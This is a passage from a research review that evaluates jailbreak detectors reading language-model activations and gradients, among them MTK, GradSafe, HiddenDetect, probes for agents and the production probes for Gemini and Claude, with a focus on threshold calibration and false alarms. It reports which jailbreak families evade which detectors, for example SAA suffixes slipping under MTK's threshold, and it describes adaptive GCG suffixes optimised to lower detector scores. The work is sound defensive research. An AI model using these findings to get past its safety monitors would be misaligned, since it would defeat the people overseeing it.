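MTK, the most elaborate, comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. Its reference set holds 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. For a new prompt, MTK takes the last token's activation vector at one layer, sorts the 1,600 reference prompts by their distance from it, and averages the positions of the ten nearest harmless ones. If m_j malicious prompts are closer than the j-th nearest harmless prompt, this average is

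r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σ m_j, summed over j from 1 to k, with k = 10.

The lowest possible value is 5.5, when the ten nearest reference prompts are all harmless. If three malicious prompts are nearer than the ten nearest harmless ones, the value is 8.5. Repeating this at every layer gives a list of ranks. Zhang and colleagues expect a jailbreak to start out near the malicious prompts and drift towards the harmless ones in later layers. MTK trains an isolation forest, an algorithm for finding outliers, on the lists from harmless prompts. The algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random values and gives high scores to points that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. MTK therefore flags prompts with unusual ranks, which may not be malicious.

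*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reads gradients instead of activations. It pairs each prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes how a small change to each of the model's parameters would change the likelihood of that reply. The score is the average cosine similarity between these gradients and those of two unsafe reference prompts, using only the parts of the model where the unsafe prompts' gradients resemble each other and differ from those of two safe prompts. Xie and colleagues used a threshold of 0.25 on both of their benchmarks without explaining how they chose it. Their precision and recall on XSTest imply that GradSafe flagged 32 of the 250 safe prompts, or 13%.

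*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs that the model is about to refuse. It converts the last token's activations at each layer into scores for every word in the vocabulary, compares these with a list of refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal", and adds up the similarities over a range of layers. Jiang, Gao and colleagues built the method for models that accept images, so the version in this study is an adaptation to text. They reported only AUROC and left the threshold to the user.

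The last two detectors are simpler. The linear probe is a logistic regression trained on MTK's 1,600 reference prompts. Windowed perplexity, the text-only baseline, is a perplexity filter that scores one stretch of the prompt at a time.

The attacks in all twelve families come from MTK's public release. SAA wraps a request in a hand-written template and adds a suffix found by random search, while nanoGCG finds its suffix with gradients. One family translates requests into Zulu. AutoDAN evolves templates, and DrAttack splits a request into parts. IJP collects jailbreaks that people posted online. TAP and PAIR both use a second language model to refine the prompt. PAP uses persuasion and counts as three families, one for each model that wrote the prompts. JailJudge takes its prompts from a benchmark for judging jailbreaks.

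### Thresholds from curated instructions

The frozen thresholds come from 200 prompts in the instruction dataset Dolly, with a target false-positive rate of 5%. The table shows the share of 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, that raised an alarm at those thresholds.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
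| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Only HiddenDetect on Mistral stayed within the 5% budget. It was also the only one of the 20 detector–model pairs to do so on WildChat, a second collection of user prompts, although HiddenDetect on Llama-3 exceeded the budget there only slightly, at 5.2%.

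A threshold set on 200 prompts often misses its target by chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that if Dolly prompts and user prompts were interchangeable, the measured rate would stay below about 9% in 95% of cases. This limit is higher than the 7.7% that the Beta formula gives for the true rate at the same confidence, because testing on 500 prompts adds sampling error. Sixteen of the 20 rates in the table are above 9%, and most pairs remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

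The small calibration set doesn't explain the result either. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave a lower false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts than the Dolly threshold did. Thresholds also transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not perfectly.

Some of the gap for MTK and the linear probe arises because their reference set includes 300 Dolly prompts. The calibration set excludes those 300 but contains other Dolly prompts. Both detectors give these low scores, which lowers the threshold. An operator could avoid this by calibrating on a source that isn't in the reference set. This overlap in sources can't account for everything, because GradSafe and windowed perplexity use no Dolly prompts as references, and GradSafe has the highest rate in the table.

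User traffic may also contain attacks mislabeled as harmless, especially in WildChat, where labeling is automatic. Removing the WildChat prompts with explicit jailbreak markers barely changed the results. Subtler attacks could remain, but they would have to be very common to explain rates above 20%.

### Thresholds reset on user prompts

For the held-out recalibration, Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested it on the other 500. MTK's false-positive rate fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%, and no detector's rate exceeded 7.2%.

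Detection rates, averaged over the twelve families, also fell. MTK's dropped from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2, the linear probe's from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna, and GradSafe's from 75.4% to 35.0% on Mistral. At the frozen thresholds, these detectors had caught many of the attacks only because the thresholds allowed a false-alarm rate well above the budget. HiddenDetect's detection rate on Mistral rose from 3.7% to 9.4% because its frozen threshold had been too high.

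The results behind these averages differ widely between families. The table gives MTK's AUROC for each family, followed by the share of attacks MTK detected at the recalibrated 5% threshold.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
| Zulu | 0.902, 3.4% | 0.975, 75.2% | 0.958, 68.8% | 0.866, 10.8% |
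| AutoDAN | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
| nanoGCG | 0.914, 42.9% | 0.991, 95.2% | 0.978, 87.6% | 0.985, 92.2% |
| DrAttack | 0.922, 58.4% | 0.960, 86.2% | 0.928, 12.4% | 0.957, 78.8% |
| IJP | 0.981, 96.3% | 0.982, 93.8% | 0.985, 93.8% | 0.936, 72.5% |
| JailJudge | 0.895, 54.8% | 0.976, 87.6% | 0.918, 55.0% | 0.923, 51.2% |
| PAIR | 0.936, 76.8% | 0.956, 82.8% | 0.977, 90.6% | 0.939, 72.6% |
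| TAP | 0.944, 80.0% | 0.975, 92.0% | 0.955, 82.0% | 0.946, 82.0% |
| PAP, by GPT-3.5 | 0.949, 73.7% | 0.953, 68.4% | 0.913, 36.8% | 0.866, 52.6% |
| PAP, by GPT-4 | 0.951, 68.2% | 0.958, 72.7% | 0.940, 59.1% | 0.867, 47.7% |
| PAP, by Llama-2 | 0.916, 24.3% | 0.922, 40.5% | 0.860, 32.4% | 0.845, 27.0% |

Most families have 500 prompts, but the three PAP families have only 19, 44 and 37, TAP has 50, and IJP has 80. On Llama-2, nanoGCG has 42.

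On Llama-3, MTK caught one of 500 SAA prompts, although its AUROC for them was 0.918. If the scores followed two normal curves of equal width, as in the worked example of the first section, the same AUROC would mean that a threshold exceeded by only 5% of harmless prompts caught about 63% of attacks. MTK caught far fewer because the SAA scores are bunched together just below the threshold. Suppose every SAA prompt had the same score, and 8.2% of harmless prompts scored higher. A random SAA prompt would then outscore a random harmless prompt 91.8% of the time, but the 5% threshold would catch no SAA prompts.

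The bunching is easiest to see on Llama-2, where MTK detected 11.4% of SAA prompts at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%. With 500 harmless prompts, those rates correspond to 27 and 38 false alarms. An evaluator who pooled the harmless prompts with the 500 SAA prompts and chose the most accurate threshold would report an accuracy of at least 96%, compared with 53% at the recalibrated threshold. The gap arises because the accuracy oracle is not held to the 5% false-positive budget, not because of a calibration mistake. A slightly different calibration sample could also have changed the detection rate substantially.

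The all-or-nothing results for SAA could have been an artefact of its 500 prompts, which contain the same harmful request and differ mainly in their suffixes. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore put 850 different requests into the SAA templates. Detection hardly changed, at 11.2% on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3, 99.9% on Mistral and 1.8% on Vicuna. When they removed the suffixes, it rose to 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, but only to 6.7% on Vicuna. The attack therefore needs the suffix to evade MTK on the two Llama models, while on Vicuna the template alone is enough.

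The researchers reused the published suffixes instead of optimising new ones for each request, so some of these prompts may not work as jailbreaks. In all these tests, the detection rate is the share of attack prompts flagged, not the share of harm prevented. When the researchers checked 40 replies that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

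### The 1% budget, and two reasons for missing attacks

The next table shows the average detection rate over the twelve families, first at the 5% budget and then at 1%, with both thresholds set on ToxicChat.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 57.0%, 12.5% | 74.2%, 17.4% | 60.8%, 16.0% | 55.4%, 36.9% |
| Linear probe | 70.5%, 36.3% | 68.3%, 41.6% | 50.6%, 28.6% | 40.3%, 18.8% |
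| GradSafe | 69.7%, 22.0% | 64.6%, 20.0% | 35.0%, 17.8% | 41.0%, 21.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 48.8%, 7.9% | 8.5%, 1.2% | 9.4%, 0.8% | 52.9%, 26.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 25.2%, 17.1% | 23.3%, 16.0% | 21.3%, 12.3% | 12.1%, 8.5% |

With a 1% budget, the best internal detector, the linear probe on Llama-3, catches 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK has a higher mean AUROC on the same model (0.962 against 0.938) but catches less than half as many attacks, so choosing between the two by AUROC would give an operator with that budget the worse detector. The averages give each family equal weight, so the 19 persuasion prompts by GPT-3.5 count as much as 500 SAA prompts.

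The table doesn't compare the methods on equal terms. GradSafe's official configuration exists only for Llama-2, and the researchers ported it to the other three models. HiddenDetect's results may depend heavily on which layers it reads. Jiang and colleagues chose layers 16 to 29 using twelve example prompts on an image-and-text model built on Vicuna, and the text version uses that range on every model. HiddenDetect's mean AUROC is 0.930 on Vicuna and 0.893 on Llama-2, but 0.591 on Llama-3 and 0.626 on Mistral. It might do better on Llama-3 and Mistral with layers chosen for those models.

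A detector can miss an attack because its score ranks the attack too low or because the score falls just short of the threshold. On Llama-3, HiddenDetect has an AUROC of 0.090 for SAA, so a harmless user prompt scores as more suspicious than an attack about 91% of the time. The linear probe's AUROC is 0.586. With either detector, a threshold low enough to catch most of these attacks would also flag a large share of ordinary traffic, so only a different score would help. MTK ranks SAA attacks well but misses those that fall just short of the threshold, and allowing slightly more false positives would catch many more of them. Its AUROC of 0.918 on Llama-3 means that it must begin to detect attacks by the time the false-positive rate reaches 8.2%.

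The second kind of miss is common. Of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model, 11 have at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of 0.85 or higher but a detection rate below 20% at the 5% budget. Nine such pairings remain when SAA is excluded, and the Zulu translations account for eight of them. Tehabsim and colleagues call these misses operating-point failures. Recalibration can't fix them because the threshold is already set to the budget. The operator has to accept more false alarms or find a score that separates attacks more widely from benign prompts.

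The perplexity baseline is weak overall, but it catches every SAA prompt on three of the four models even at the 1% budget, presumably because the suffixes are improbable text. The internal detectors catch at most 0.4% of them at that budget, except for GradSafe on Vicuna, which catches 9.8%. Tehabsim and colleagues suggest perplexity as a complementary signal, but they don't test combining two detectors under one shared false-positive budget.

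### How the reference set changes detection

For MTK, one random seed determines the reference set, the sample of attack prompts and the random cuts of the isolation forest. Tehabsim and colleagues ran seeds 0 to 49 on each model, and added the released seed where it fell outside that range. Overall AUROC changed little between seeds, but detection of individual families sometimes varied widely. On Mistral, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30.3%. The 100% in the family table comes from the released seed. In every run, MTK caught less than 20% of at least one family with 50 or more prompts.

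To test whether the reference set alone could cause such swings, they fixed the attack prompts and the forest and redrew only the reference set. Detection of SAA on Mistral still ranged from 0% to 100%. They caution that the differences between reference sets did not always exceed the uncertainty from sampling the prompts, so the reference set isn't necessarily the largest source of variation.

The released seed ranked second by mean AUROC among 50 runs on Llama-2 and first on the other three models. Tehabsim and colleagues do not infer why these seeds were selected, and the ranking alone doesn't show that anyone chose them by their test results. An operator who draws a fresh reference set will probably get a somewhat lower AUROC than with the released configuration, and may detect individual attacks at very different rates.

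Next, the researchers replaced 200 of the reference set's 800 malicious prompts, either with ordinary harmful requests from the same source or with prompts in the SAA format that did not appear in the test. After each change, they refitted the isolation forest and reset the threshold to the 5% budget. The table gives the share of SAA prompts detected, followed by the average for the other eleven families. Each entry is an average over three reference sets.

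| Replacement | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0%, 61.0% | 0.2%, 78.5% | 43.8%, 47.2% | 1.1%, 56.3% |
| Ordinary harmful requests | 0.0%, 55.5% | 0.2%, 78.9% | 35.7%, 41.7% | 0.9%, 55.9% |
| SAA-format prompts | 70.6%, 56.4% | 100%, 72.7% | 32.4%, 9.5% | 100%, 49.2% |

On three models, MTK detected SAA far better when its reference set contained examples of the attack, but its detection rate on the other families fell by about five to seven percentage points. On Mistral, it detected SAA slightly less often and nearly everything else much less often. The released code for Mistral compares each prompt's activations with reference activations from a neighbouring layer, which the researchers left unchanged and which may have affected this result. The gains are also for an attack the defender already knows, and putting SAA prompts in the reference set gives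 up MTK's main selling point, that it needs no jailbreak examples.

MTK's scoring method helps explain these results. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts have fewer malicious reference prompts among their nearest neighbours than harmless user prompts do, so the forest can flag them only if having so few is unusual. On Mistral, SAA prompts have more malicious neighbours than harmless user prompts do, and the released configuration catches them all.

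A few faulty reference prompts can affect the ranking. The source of most of MTK's malicious reference prompts contains three formatting artefacts. All three are in the released reference set for Llama-2, and they often rank close to SAA prompts. Over 50 draws, the AUROC for SAA rose with the number of these artefacts in the set, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Replacing them with ordinary malicious prompts lowered the AUROC, while replacing ordinary prompts had much less effect. Detection at the 5% budget depended little on the artefacts. The AUROC of 0.94 for SAA on Llama-2 is therefore partly due to artefacts left in the data, and it is a poor guide to detection in any case.

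GradSafe's performance also depends on its reference prompts, as Xie and colleagues found in their own tests. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve on XSTest, which, like AUROC, uses no threshold. Their published pair of unsafe prompts scored 0.936. Pairs drawn at random from a pool of ten averaged 0.911, with a standard deviation of 0.042, and using all ten scored 0.932. Changing the safe reference prompts made almost no difference.

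### MTK's published results beside these

Zhang and colleagues report that MTK, with a threshold set on 200 Dolly prompts, detects 95% of GCG attacks on Llama-2, with false-positive rates of 5% on ordinary harmless prompts and 2% on over-refusal prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues roughly reproduced the first two figures with the same kind of threshold, catching 39 of 42 nanoGCG prompts (93%) with a false-positive rate near 5% on other Dolly prompts. That threshold has a false-positive rate of 23.6% on ToxicChat. MTK catches 18 of the 42 attacks when the threshold is reset for ToxicChat.

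Ranking performance is similar in the two studies. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison uses ToxicChat for its harmless prompts and gives a mean AUROC of 0.940 over ten attacks and four models, while Tehabsim and colleagues found averages between 0.912 and 0.962. Zhang and colleagues say that they calibrated a threshold on 20% of their validation data, but the released code doesn't include this step, and their main results table contains only AUROC. They give detection rates at several false-positive budgets only for GCG: 93% at 5%, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. The 93% rate is within the range of the recalibrated results for nanoGCG on Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, which is 88% to 95%. But GCG is one of the attacks that MTK handles best on those models, so readers couldn't have predicted from these rates how MTK would do on SAA or PAP.

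MTK's 2% rate on over-refusal prompts was measured on prompts from OR-Bench, which also supplied 200 of the 800 harmless prompts in its reference set. So although the threshold was frozen, the score had already been fitted to prompts of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that MTK needs such prompts as references. They also gave the competing detectors extra OR-Bench prompts for training, which lowered the false-positive rates of all seven but usually reduced detection somewhat. They didn't test MTK on an over-refusal set that was absent from its references, or report its rate on OR-Bench without those 200 prompts.

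They also used only OR-Bench prompts that the language model had answered, arguing that no detector relying on the model's internals could recognise the refused ones as harmless. This removes the hardest cases, because such a detector is likely to raise a false alarm on a prompt that the model refuses by mistake.

Some of MTK's settings may also have been chosen using the attack results. With 200 reference prompts of each kind, MTK's average AUROC over three attacks is 0.838. It peaks at 0.938 with 800, the default, and falls to 0.912 with 1,200 and 0.906 with 1,600. Zhang and colleagues describe performance above 800 as robust. The default distance measure, ratio of harmless to malicious references and isolation forest settings are also the best or among the best in their comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues don't mention using separate data to choose these settings. When they varied the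 sources of the reference prompts, the AUROC averaged 0.880.

### Attackers who know the detector

Tehabsim and colleagues assume an attacker who submits published jailbreaks without trying to evade the detector. An operator may therefore see higher miss rates than the study reports if attackers do try to evade it.

Zhang and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes to produce both a harmful reply and a low detector score. They set each detector's threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on Dolly. HiddenDetect caught 4% of these attacks on Llama-2 and none on Vicuna, GradSafe caught 12% and none, and MTK caught 76% and 85%.

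MTK was harder to attack because its ranks change in jumps and give an optimiser no gradient to follow, so Zhang and colleagues instead had the attack move a prompt's activations closer to the harmless reference prompts and away from the malicious ones. They concede that a stronger attack might succeed. The threshold is also of the kind that flagged about a quarter of harmless ToxicChat prompts on these two models. Resetting it to flag 5% of harmless user prompts would lower the detection of ordinary attacks and probably of adaptive ones too, but neither study measured by how much.

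## Detectors that watch agents, and detectors in deployed products

The false-positive rates in the last section are per prompt. An agent is a language model that completes a task by calling tools and reading what they return. A detector watching an agent has many chances to raise an alarm during one task, and one false alarm may be enough to stop the work. Gao's 2026 study therefore counts false alarms per task. He tested activation-based detectors in four settings, with thresholds fixed before the test, and none met his requirements for a usable alarm.

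### One task, many chances to raise an alarm

Call each step that the detector scores a row. If every row of a harmless task has a probability p of a false alarm, and the n rows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the task is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A 5% rate per row becomes 23% over five rows, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. To keep the rate for a ten-row task at 5%, the rate per row would have to be about 0.5%.

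The rows of a real task share much of their text, so their alarms tend to coincide. If each task has ten rows and the alarm rate per row is 5%, the share of tasks with at least one alarm is 5% when all ten rows always alarm together and 50% when no two ever do. It could be anywhere between those values, and testing more rows doesn't narrow the range.

Gao represents each harmless calibration task by its highest score and sets the threshold on these maxima. A harmless task raises a false alarm exactly when its maximum exceeds the threshold, so the calibration theory for single prompts also applies to tasks, even if the rows within a task are dependent. However, the sample is smaller, because 100 tasks of ten rows each provide 100 independent values rather than 1,000.

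### Four settings with locked thresholds

| Setting | What the detector predicts | Unit for counting alarms | Negative calibration units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether an input describes a high-stakes situation | One input | 69 |
| LASR | Whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request | One request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey an instruction planted in a tool's output | One case, attempted ten times | 100 |
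| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web agent will fail its task | One task template | 23 |

A negative unit contains at least one example that should not raise an alarm. None of these is strictly a jailbreak test, although AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, comes close. The results are therefore better evidence of how thresholds behave than of how many jailbreaks a probe would catch.

In each setting, Gao compared a detector that reads only text, one that reads only activations, and a combination of the two. For Models Under Pressure, the text detector uses only the wording. In the other settings, it also uses forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. A strong text detector is a fair baseline because the language model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain information that the full text lacks. They can only make that information easier to extract, or let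 a detector extract it with less compute.

Gao set thresholds for false-positive budgets of 5% and 10%, using the certified ranks described in the second section. These thresholds normally keep the false-positive rate below the budget.

| Setting | Detector | AUROC | 5% threshold: false positives, detected | 10% threshold: false positives, detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Text | 0.940 | 0.3%, 37.8% | 5.0%, 66.6% |
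| | Activations | 0.945 | 1.0%, 50.0% | 2.0%, 64.6% |
| | Combined | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64.2% | 2.3%, 74.2% |
| LASR | Text | 0.899 | 4.7%, 61.3% | 11.8%, 74.1% |
| | Activations | 0.934 | 1.8%, 71.9% | 8.7%, 77.8% |
| | Combined | 0.935 | 2.4%, 71.9% | 9.1%, 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 2.7%, 5.3% | 20.0%, 57.9% |
| | Activations, last token | 0.803 | 0%, 5.3% | 18.7%, 52.6% |
| | Combined | 0.799 | 0%, 2.6% | 20.0%, 57.9% |
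| | Activations, averaged | 0.922 (single attempts) | 0%, 0% | 0%, 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Activations | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

Gao asks three separate questions about such results. Are there enough independent calibration units to certify a threshold? Do the positive examples score above even the highest-scoring negative ones? Are new tasks similar enough to the calibration tasks for the threshold to carry over? More calibration data can make a threshold certifiable, but it can't separate overlapping scores or make new tasks resemble the calibration tasks.

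#### Where activations helped

On Models Under Pressure, adding activations to the text detector raised detection at the 5% threshold by 26 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 43). At the 10% threshold, the gain was 8 points, and the interval included zero. On LASR, the gains were 11 and 4 points, and both intervals were above zero. Of the 969 requests in the official LASR test, 207 also appear in the training data. On the other 762, the gain at the 5% threshold was still 8 points.

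Gao had required a detection rate of at least 80% at both thresholds, and neither setting reached it. The certified thresholds are cautious, but that explains only part of the shortfall. With an ordinary 5% threshold on LASR, the activation detector would have caught 75% instead of 72%. The main problem is that too many refused requests score no higher than the highest-scoring answered requests. Gao chose the 80% requirement himself, and an operator with another safeguard might accept less. Both analyses are retrospective, because he had already seen earlier results on these benchmarks.

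AUROC was a poor guide to improving the LASR detector. Gao retrained it to improve its ranking only at false-positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold it caught more refusals (81% instead of 78%) and raised fewer false alarms (6.7% instead of 8.7%). This was an exploratory result on test data he had already inspected, and a similar attempt at the 5% threshold lowered detection from 72% to 57%.

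#### AgentDojo

In every AgentDojo case, a tool returns text containing a planted instruction, and the detector reads the agent's activations at the next step, before the agent acts. Gao ran each case ten times with different random seeds. A false alarm is a flag on a run in which the agent would have ignored the instruction. An operator might not mind such an alarm, since the text did contain an attack.

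The detector that averages activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the locked 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. With 38 cases, a true detection rate of up to 9% could give this result. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because the AUROC is calculated over single attempts and the detection rate over cases. The detector raised no false alarms at either threshold, so both thresholds may have been too high for the test cases. An oracle threshold would have helped to show whether the threshold or the score caused the misses, but Gao doesn't report one.

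The detectors he had designated as primary failed in the opposite direction at the 10% threshold, raising too many false alarms. The last-token detector flagged 14 of the 75 negative cases (18.7%), and the combined detector flagged 15 (20.0%). If the test cases had come from the same population as the calibration cases, about four false alarms would have been typical and 14 or more would have had a 0.2% chance. The calibration and test cases used different user tasks, and the threshold evidently did not carry over.

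For the last-token detector, the 5% and 10% thresholds are the second- and fifth-highest of the 100 calibration scores. Moving from the 5% threshold to the 10% threshold raised detected cases from 2 to 20 and false alarms from 0 to 14. Many scores must therefore lie in a narrow band, as MTK's scores for SAA attacks do.

An average over all cases also hides where the alarms occur. At the 5% threshold, every detected case involved the simulated Slack workspace, one of four environments. Both of the text detector's false alarms occurred there too, so its false-positive rate was 14% on Slack and 2.7% overall.

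The results also depend on the number of attempts per case. When Gao recalculated them with one attempt per case, detection at the 10% threshold ranged from 5% to 94% for the text detector and from 0% to 96% for the combined one, depending on the seed. He did this after the main test, with small samples. A product that runs each task once needs its own calibration, and so does one that stops at the first alarm, because stopping prevents later attempts.

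Gao had set a minimum of 40 positive cases beforehand, but the test had only 38. He labeled it insufficient and did not add more cases.

#### ST-WebAgentBench

The activation detector for web agents had an AUROC of 0.874, but it had only 23 negative calibration templates, and certifying even a 10% false-positive budget takes 29. With too few templates, Gao's procedure sets the threshold to infinity, so the detector never raises an alarm. He reports this as an abstention because a false-positive rate of 0% would be true but meaningless. The shortage is easy to overlook when counting rows instead of templates, since the test set alone has 2,237 rows.

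Gao does not conclude that activation-based detectors fail in general. The AgentDojo and web-agent tests each used one layer of one small model, and the four settings are not a random sample of applications.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Reading activations is cheap, which is why developers of commercial models want probes to screen all their traffic. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its error rates on validation data,

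Σ wᵢ eᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where eᵢ is the error rate on prompt set i. The weight is 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for misses, and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions. According to their overview of the data, only ordinary short prompts and short attacks were used for validation, so in practice the false-positive rate counted ten times as much as the miss rate. (An appendix lists validation prompts of other kinds without saying whether they influenced the threshold.)

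The thresholds are frozen under the definitions used here. The researchers also deliberately made the test prompts different from the validation prompts. For example, none of the ordinary validation prompts involve coding, while all of the ordinary test prompts do. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was instructed to classify the same prompts.

| Test prompts | Selected probe | Linear probe, averaged | MultiMax probe, 20 heads | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
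|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False positives** | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 6.7% | 11.4% | 6.0% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 11.5% | 8.2% | 9.8% | 19.7% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 1.2% | 0.5% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| **Misses** | | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 13.7% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 3.0% | 99.1% | 0% | 6.1% |
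| Attacks over several turns | 26.3% | 63.3% | 20.9% | 13.5% |
| Published jailbreaks | 2.4% | 70.5% | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 47.6% | 38.5% | 20.7% |

The ordinary long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens and show Gao's problem at the token level. The MultiMax probe scores each token on 20 learned scales, called heads, and adds up the highest score on each. A long prompt has many more tokens that could score high, so a threshold that flags 1.1% of short prompts flags 82% of long ones. Averaging instead misses 99% of long attacks. The selected probe computes a weighted average over every ten-token window and keeps the highest, which works at both lengths.

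The rates on harmless security prompts are imprecise. Judging by the percentages, they come from only 149 questions and 61 conversations, compared with 33,132 ordinary short prompts.

Kramár and colleagues initially gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because too many attacks got through. With the old weight, the selected probe flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts and missed 17% of short attacks. They publish both sets of results but don't say whether validation or test results prompted the change.

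They also report how much choosing the random seed with an oracle would have helped. They trained each kind of probe with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. For a standard attention probe, that seed had a weighted test error of 3.5%. The seed that did best on the test data had an error of 1.8%, lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 2.0%. Some of the gap between the two seeds may be luck, and the researchers suggest that better validation data might close part of it.

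A cascade combines the probe with Gemini, using two thresholds. The probe alone decides when its score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and Gemini decides the cases in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide. The researchers set the cascade's rules on validation data but used the test results to find the best share of prompts to send. They consider this harmless because only one parameter varies.

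Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. All their error rates come from test sets, though some of the ordinary prompts in those sets were sampled from real traffic. They do not report the deployed threshold, the false-positive rate on live traffic, the share of live prompts that go to a second classifier, or what happens to a user's request after an alarm.

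### Anthropic's probes for Claude

In their 2025 post on low-compute monitors, Cunningham and colleagues varied the share of test prompts that a probe passed to a full-sized classifier, rather than fixing a threshold. The best first-stage monitors cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The test used no live traffic, and the people who wrote the attacks were not trying to evade the probes. The design treats every prompt below the probe's threshold as harmless, so an attack that fools the probe never reaches the stronger classifier.

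Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, took the idea into production. Their system looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations throughout each exchange, meaning the user's prompt and the model's reply. If its score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too. The final score combines both, using the values before they are squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

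final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

In a December 2025 shadow deployment, which scored live traffic without blocking it, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%. A first-stage false alarm uses some extra computation but doesn't block the user, so the probe's threshold can be far lower than if the probe were used alone.

The paper also gives live rates for three earlier systems that didn't use activations:

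| System | Threshold set to flag | Flagged on live traffic | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.1% of WildChat | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.1% of WildChat | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.1% of WildChat, second classifier alone | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Not stated | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

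The first three systems stayed within the 0.1% budget on live traffic, unlike nearly all the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated on curated instructions. One likely reason is that WildChat consists of real user conversations. Another is that weapons questions are rare in ordinary chats, so few harmless prompts come near the threshold. For the probe-based system, Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their offline comparisons to 0.1% of WildChat, but they don't say which data they used to set the production threshold.

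Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a public summary, calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries flagged. Live traffic has no labels, so some flagged queries may have been real attacks, and there may have been fewer false alarms than the figure suggests.

Anthropic also describes the result as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. That figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which measured the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 additional refusals. The newer paper's own version of the older design flagged 0.073% of live traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

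The false-alarm rate is also per query. If an agent sent 200 harmless queries per session and false alarms were independent, a rate of 0.05% would interrupt nearly 10% of sessions. The true figure is probably lower because alarms probably cluster in a few sessions, but Anthropic gives no rate per session or per user.

The miss rate on live traffic can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many attacks went unflagged. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people hired to break the safeguards, the attack success rate against the probe alone was about 1.4% with its threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. The researchers also combined the probe with other classifiers, using the weights that worked best on these same exchanges, which is an oracle choice. This choice probably made little difference when the probe was combined with the Haiku classifier, since equal weights did nearly as well.

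For the complete system, they report serious vulnerabilities instead of misses. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Attackers found one in an estimated 1,736 hours, or 0.005 per thousand queries. This is the lowest rate in the table, but because it is based on a single event, its 95% interval extends to about 0.028, above the rates of all three earlier systems.

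The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. This is the closest result to an over-refusal test, and the paper gives no figures for it.

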